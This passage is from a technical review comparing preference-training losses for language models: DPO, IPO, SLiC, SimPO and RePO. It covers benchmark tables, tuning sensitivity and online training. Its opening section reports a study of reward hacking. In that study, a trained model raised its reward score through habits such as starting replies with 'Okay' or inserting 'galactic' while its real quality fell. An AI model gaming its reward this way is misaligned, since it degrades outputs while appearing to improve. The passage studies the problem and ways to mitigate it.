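There is little direct evidence on these predictions. Testing them would require training otherwise identical reward models, one with a plain logistic loss, one with a shift and one with a cap, and then comparing how quality changes with KL divergence as a language model trains on each. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, so it shows the problem but doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

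A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. In both tasks, the reward score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

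A smaller reward gap would probably slow such habits without removing them. As long as the reward model scores replies that begin with "Okay" slightly higher, GRPO reinforces them relative to the rest of the group. Baldo and colleagues instead used another language model to look for suspicious patterns during training and subtracted a penalty from responses that showed them. The final scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, even though the reward model's scores were lower than without the penalties.

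New preference data can also correct the reward model's errors. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization diminished over repeated rounds of training as the reward models came closer to the gold model. But when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors they had already discovered, the language model still hacked it.

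## Which loss does best in direct comparisons?

In most published tables, DPO beats IPO by a few points. Hinge losses score above or below DPO depending on what else differs between the methods. Few of these tables can show that the shape of the loss caused the difference.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each loss needs its own search over β and the learning rate, because a comparison that tries only one setting per loss could favor either one. Using the same β for both losses isn't neutral, since DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with a target of 20 nats. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much β and the learning rate matter for DPO alone, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination rated 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 84%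 of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the model it started from was 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point.

Borrowing settings from another experiment doesn't solve this. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that did best on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine shared settings on another. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss performed about halfway between the best and the worst. *SLIME* compares DPO and SimPO with a newer method and keeps each method's settings fixed across models for fairness, but this is fair only if the fixed settings suit every method equally well.

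Comparisons should also use the same reference model and preference pairs for every loss, and apply a hinge loss to the same margin as DPO. They should correct win rates for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. They should also report results at equal KL divergence, since IPO's advantage in the Pythia runs of Rafailov and colleagues appeared mainly at equal β.

Finally, each loss needs several training runs. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) gives errors on AlpacaEval 2 of about 1.4 points for raw win rates and 0.8 for length-controlled ones. Sampling 805 questions would produce errors of about that size, so the reported errors probably leave out differences between training runs. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, repeated their runs with three seeds. The win rate of one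 preference-trained model over another had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points across seed pairings. Sampling 2,000 prompts would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point. A 2-point lead from one run of each loss is therefore weak evidence that the leading loss is better.

### SimPO's benchmark table

Several later papers reuse results that Meng and colleagues published with SimPO in 2024. The scores are now dated, but they did much to establish the usual ranking. For the base model, the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned model, the pairs were the best and worst of its own responses to the same prompts, as scored by PairRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and win rates on Arena-Hard (AH), in percent.

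| Method | Mistral-7B base, AE | Mistral-7B base, AH | Mistral-7B instruct, AE | Mistral-7B instruct, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| SLiC | 10.9 | 7.3 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, Deng and colleagues list 40.3% for DPO, 35.6% for IPO and 26.9% for SLiC on AlpacaEval 2.

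SLiC's low scores are weak evidence about saturation. The version in this table has no reference model, so its hinge acts on the trained model's own log-probability gap, and it includes the original algorithm's supervised term. Zhao and colleagues later found that adding a supervised term to a length-normalized DPO loss lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points. Newer papers still use this form of SLiC as a baseline. For example, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it with both a target and a weight on the supervised term.

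With IPO, the problem is instead the range of settings that researchers usually try. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) follows SimPO's search strategy and tunes the learning rate separately for each method, which is good practice. It tries β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and τ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for IPO. If the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, the IPO targets are 50, 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. Near the reference model, the DPO settings behave like IPO targets of 200, 40 and 20 nats, so three of the four IPO settings keep the model much closer to the reference than any DPO setting does. If the code averages over tokens instead, the IPO targets for 200-token responses range from 100 to 10,000 nats, and two of the four are looser than any DPO setting.

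The ranking can also change when the experiments are rerun. *RePO* follows the SimPO recipe, but its results on the instruction-tuned Mistral model put IPO ahead of DPO. DPO scored 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, down from 26.8% in the original experiments, and IPO scored 22.3%, up from 20.3%. The evaluation may explain part of the discrepancy, since the untuned model's score also changed, from 17.1% to 19.0%. DPO and IPO tied in the combined scores that Sun and colleagues reported for Mistral.

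### RainbowPO's test of the link function

Zhao and colleagues came closer to isolating the squared loss. They split DPO into parts and changed one at a time, including the link function, their name for the function that turns a margin into a loss. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a reward model, and tuned the settings for DPO and IPO separately. They didn't test a hinge loss.

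The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges, with "LC" for length-controlled.

| Training | GPT-4 judge, LC | GPT-4 judge, raw | Llama-3-70B judge, LC | Llama-3-70B judge, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 38.0 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 54.0 |
| IPO, 1 epoch | 34.8 | 34.5 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DPO, 3 epochs | 41.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| IPO, 3 epochs | 39.5 | 39.1 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

IPO trailed by about 3 points on every measure after one epoch. After three, its average deficit was 1.7 points (the paper reports 1.2, which doesn't match the four differences it lists). A bounded loss should gain on an unbounded one as training continues, and the gap did narrow, but by too little to distinguish from noise. DPO also improved between one and three epochs, so on this dataset its growing margins had not yet hurt quality.

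Tuning could account for much of the difference. Further adjustment of DPO's settings raised its length-controlled rate by 1.8 points, from 41.9% to 43.7%, compared with the 2.4-point gap between DPO and IPO at three epochs. To keep the search manageable, Zhao and colleagues usually retuned only the settings they expected to matter most and held the learning rate fixed. Normalizing DPO's log-ratios by length added 2.4 points and shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942. Adding a target shift to DPO steadily lowered its scores as the shift grew.

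### RePO and the hinge limit of SimPO

RePO replaces SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge and otherwise keeps its margin. Let M be the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The RePO loss is

max(0, γ − M).

A pair stops contributing once M exceeds γ. With a typical γ of 0.4 and two 200-token responses, this happens at a total gap of about 80 nats, a much looser cap than IPO's 5 nats at τ = 0.1.

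*RePO* derives the hinge loss as a limit of SimPO. It writes SimPO's loss as −log σ(β(M − γ)), with β multiplying γ as well as M, so the gradient with respect to M has magnitude β · σ(β(γ − M)) for each pair. As β grows, the σ factor approaches 1 for pairs below γ and 0 for pairs above it. For a pair at M = 0.8 with γ = 0.4, the factor is 0.31 at β = 2, 0.018 at β = 10 and zero in the limit.

The paper's lemma equates the two gradients in this limit, but SimPO's gradient also has a factor of β, which goes to infinity. The proof relies on an optimizer such as Adam to cancel it. More precisely, SimPO's loss divided by β converges to the hinge. The limit keeps the target margin only because the shift is inside the brackets, where β multiplies it. In SimPO's original form, β doesn't multiply γ, so the limit is a hinge at zero, much like Kruzhilov's limit for DPO.

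A second theorem shows that max(0, −x), suitably scaled, is the tightest convex function below the error count on a bounded interval. Here x is M − γ, so the count includes every pair with a margin below the target, even those the model ranks correctly. With γ = 0, a model with M = 0 on every pair would have zero loss, so the loss would also fail the calibration condition of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which it meets when γ is positive.

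The experiments used three instruction-tuned models and on-policy pairs. At γ = 0.4, the share of pairs past the target rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of 467, so more than half contributed nothing near the end of training. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The second Llama-3 column uses pairs ranked by a stronger reward model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, stronger ranking | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
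|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 26.9 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

RePO beat SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points here, and it also led on raw win rate and Arena-Hard in all four settings. This consistency is some evidence for RePO, although the twelve results come from only four pairs of trained models. A change of seed could produce any one of these differences.

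SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, and at β = 10 it performed about as well as RePO. The SimPO loss is close to a hinge at β = 10, so this result supports the idea that pairs past the target should have little influence. A developer can therefore get most of RePO's benefit by raising β. The search range listed for the SimPO baseline stopped at β = 8.

Replacing a logistic loss with a hinge changes the gradient for pairs below the target margin as well as for those above it. When applied to SimPO, a variant called RePO++ keeps the shifted logistic loss below the target γ and makes the loss constant above it, so only pairs past the target are treated differently. The table shows the change in points from adding either version to DPO or SimPO.

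| Change | Llama-3, AE (LC) | Llama-3, AE (raw) | Llama-3, AH | Gemma-2, AE (LC) | Gemma-2, AE (raw) | Gemma-2, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO to hinge | +2.1 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +3.4 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| DPO to RePO++ | +2.6 | +4.7 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| SimPO to hinge | +2.1 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| SimPO to RePO++ | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |

Flattening SimPO's loss above the target gained 0.5 to 2.3 points, so flattening alone seems to help a little or not at all. The gains over DPO are larger, but in that comparison RePO++ also adds a target shift. The shift is unlikely to explain the gains, because Zhao and colleagues found that a shift alone made DPO worse. Having an extra setting to tune is a more likely explanation. The hinge on DPO's own margin is still the best evidence in this literature that a cap improves responses, and the experiment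 is worth repeating with several seeds.

Results on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) were less consistent. On the first Llama-3 dataset, accuracy fell from 68.7% before preference training to 49.8% with DPO, 50.7% with SimPO, 58.2% with IPO and 66.5% with RePO. The smaller drops with IPO and RePO look like a benefit of staying near the starting model, but the advantage disappeared when the preference pairs changed. With the stronger ranking, DPO reached 73.0%, SimPO 71.3% and RePO 69.4%.

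Each loss had its own learning rate search, and AlpacaEval 2 controls for length. The tables give one score per method and model, without a spread over seeds, and don't compare the methods at equal KL divergence. The Mistral run of RePO used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't on the grid listed for all methods, so RePO may have had a finer search than the other methods.

### Hinge variants on a small model

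*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs with several losses. On the original AlpacaEval, DPO won 34.4% of comparisons and a hinge on DPO's margin won 34.6%. These rates are indistinguishable given a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The length-controlled win rates were 15.0% for DPO and 16.4% for the hinge, but the untuned model also scored 16.4%.

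Yao and colleagues' best method applies separate hinges to the chosen and rejected responses. Its win rate was 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for APO-zero, its smooth counterpart, which also treats the two responses separately. They suggest that easy pairs, where the longer answer wins, reach the target early, so training concentrates on harder ones. This is doubtful because, at β = 0.1, they observed that most samples never reached the target, even late in training, so the hinge could filter out few of them. Their formula for this method includes β twice, which would put the target at 100 nats instead of 10 and could explain why so few samples reached it.

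A logistic loss that stops contributing once it falls below a threshold, combined with label smoothing, scored 31.1%, below the untuned model's 32.9%. RePO++ uses a similar cutoff and improved its baselines, so whether a cutoff helps probably depends on where it falls and how much the model has learned by then.

Newer evidence hasn't settled the ranking. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, IPO scored slightly below DPO on IFEval. Mohri and Zhong's win-rate test of SA-DPO compared two logistic losses, so it doesn't help rank IPO against DPO.

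### Online training favours IPO

Calandriello and colleagues obtained the clearest win for a bounded loss, using a model that generated new pairs throughout training. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model to summarize news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled each pair, and PaLM 2 judged the results. The researchers tried five values of τ for each loss, picked the best checkpoint, and repeated training with three seeds.

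IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against DPO and the same share against SLiC. DPO and SLiC nearly tied, with DPO winning 49.3%. IPO's lead is well outside the variation between seeds. It equals about 76 Elo points, roughly a quarter of the difference between the best and worst DPO settings that Mahadik and colleagues found on another task.

A cap on the margin doesn't explain this result well, because SLiC's hinge loss has one too. The preference model supplied a probability p for each pair, and the training loss weighted the two possible labels by p and 1 − p, so DPO's best margin was also finite whenever p was below 1.

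Calandriello and colleagues offer another explanation. When both responses come from the current model, IPO's expected gradient matches that of a game between the model and a copy of itself. Each side's objective is to produce the preferred response, subject to a KL penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Online DPO generally has a different solution. The evaluation measured how often one model's responses beat another's, which is close to the game's objective.

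The comparison used the same learning rate for all methods and did not correct win rates for length or match the methods on KL divergence. IPO and DPO performed similarly when τ was small. IPO's score fell faster as τ increased, which fits its stronger restraint at the same τ.

### Fresh pairs and a moving reference

Generating new pairs can matter far more than the choice of loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses. They trained separately on general instructions, where a reward model ranked the responses, and on mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

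| Update of the generating model | AlpacaEval 2, LC (%) | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | – |
| Every step | 83.1 | 58.7 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, about ten times the usual difference between DPO and IPO. Most of the gain remained when the model generating the answers was several steps behind the one being trained. Longer answers may have contributed, since the reward model gave them higher scores, but the win rate corrects for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalized reward.

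Training can shift probability toward bad responses outside the original pairs. A cap on the margin doesn't address this problem, but fresh pairs do, because an online method will eventually sample such a response and the label can then lower its probability.

Some online recipes also replace the reference model with the current one, which weakens the cap. Margins are measured from the reference, so they all return to zero at each reset. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the push on a pair with a margin of 50 nats is 0.0007, and a reset returns it to 0.05. An IPO target then limits only the change within each round, as in REBEL. If the rounds are short, most margins also stay in the range where the logistic and squared losses behave alike.

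Resetting the reference model removes a restraint, but it sometimes made training more stable. When Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model fixed in the mathematics runs, response lengths collapsed and validation reward fell. A cap measured from the original model would not necessarily have prevented this.

These runs used only DPO's loss, so their results can be compared with the effect of a cap only across studies. Calandriello and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in their online runs, and the choice of loss did affect the results. Training with all three losses, with and without resetting the reference model, would show how much of IPO's advantage remains with resets.

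### What open model developers use

DPO is still the usual choice for training on preference pairs. Mahadik and colleagues cite the 2025 report on Tülu 3, a family of open models, as an example of a recipe that tunes DPO's β and learning rate for a particular model and dataset. Their main experiments use Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset that the developers of the open OLMo models released in 2025.

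Lanchantin and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to its simple offline training and its good performance on some tasks. They note that developers have widely adopted GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for reasoning models. These points help in choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning, but they don't show whether DPO's logistic loss should have a cap. Mahadik and colleagues, whose training and evaluation took nearly 12,000 GPU-hours, also kept the DPO loss fixed and left other preference losses to future work.
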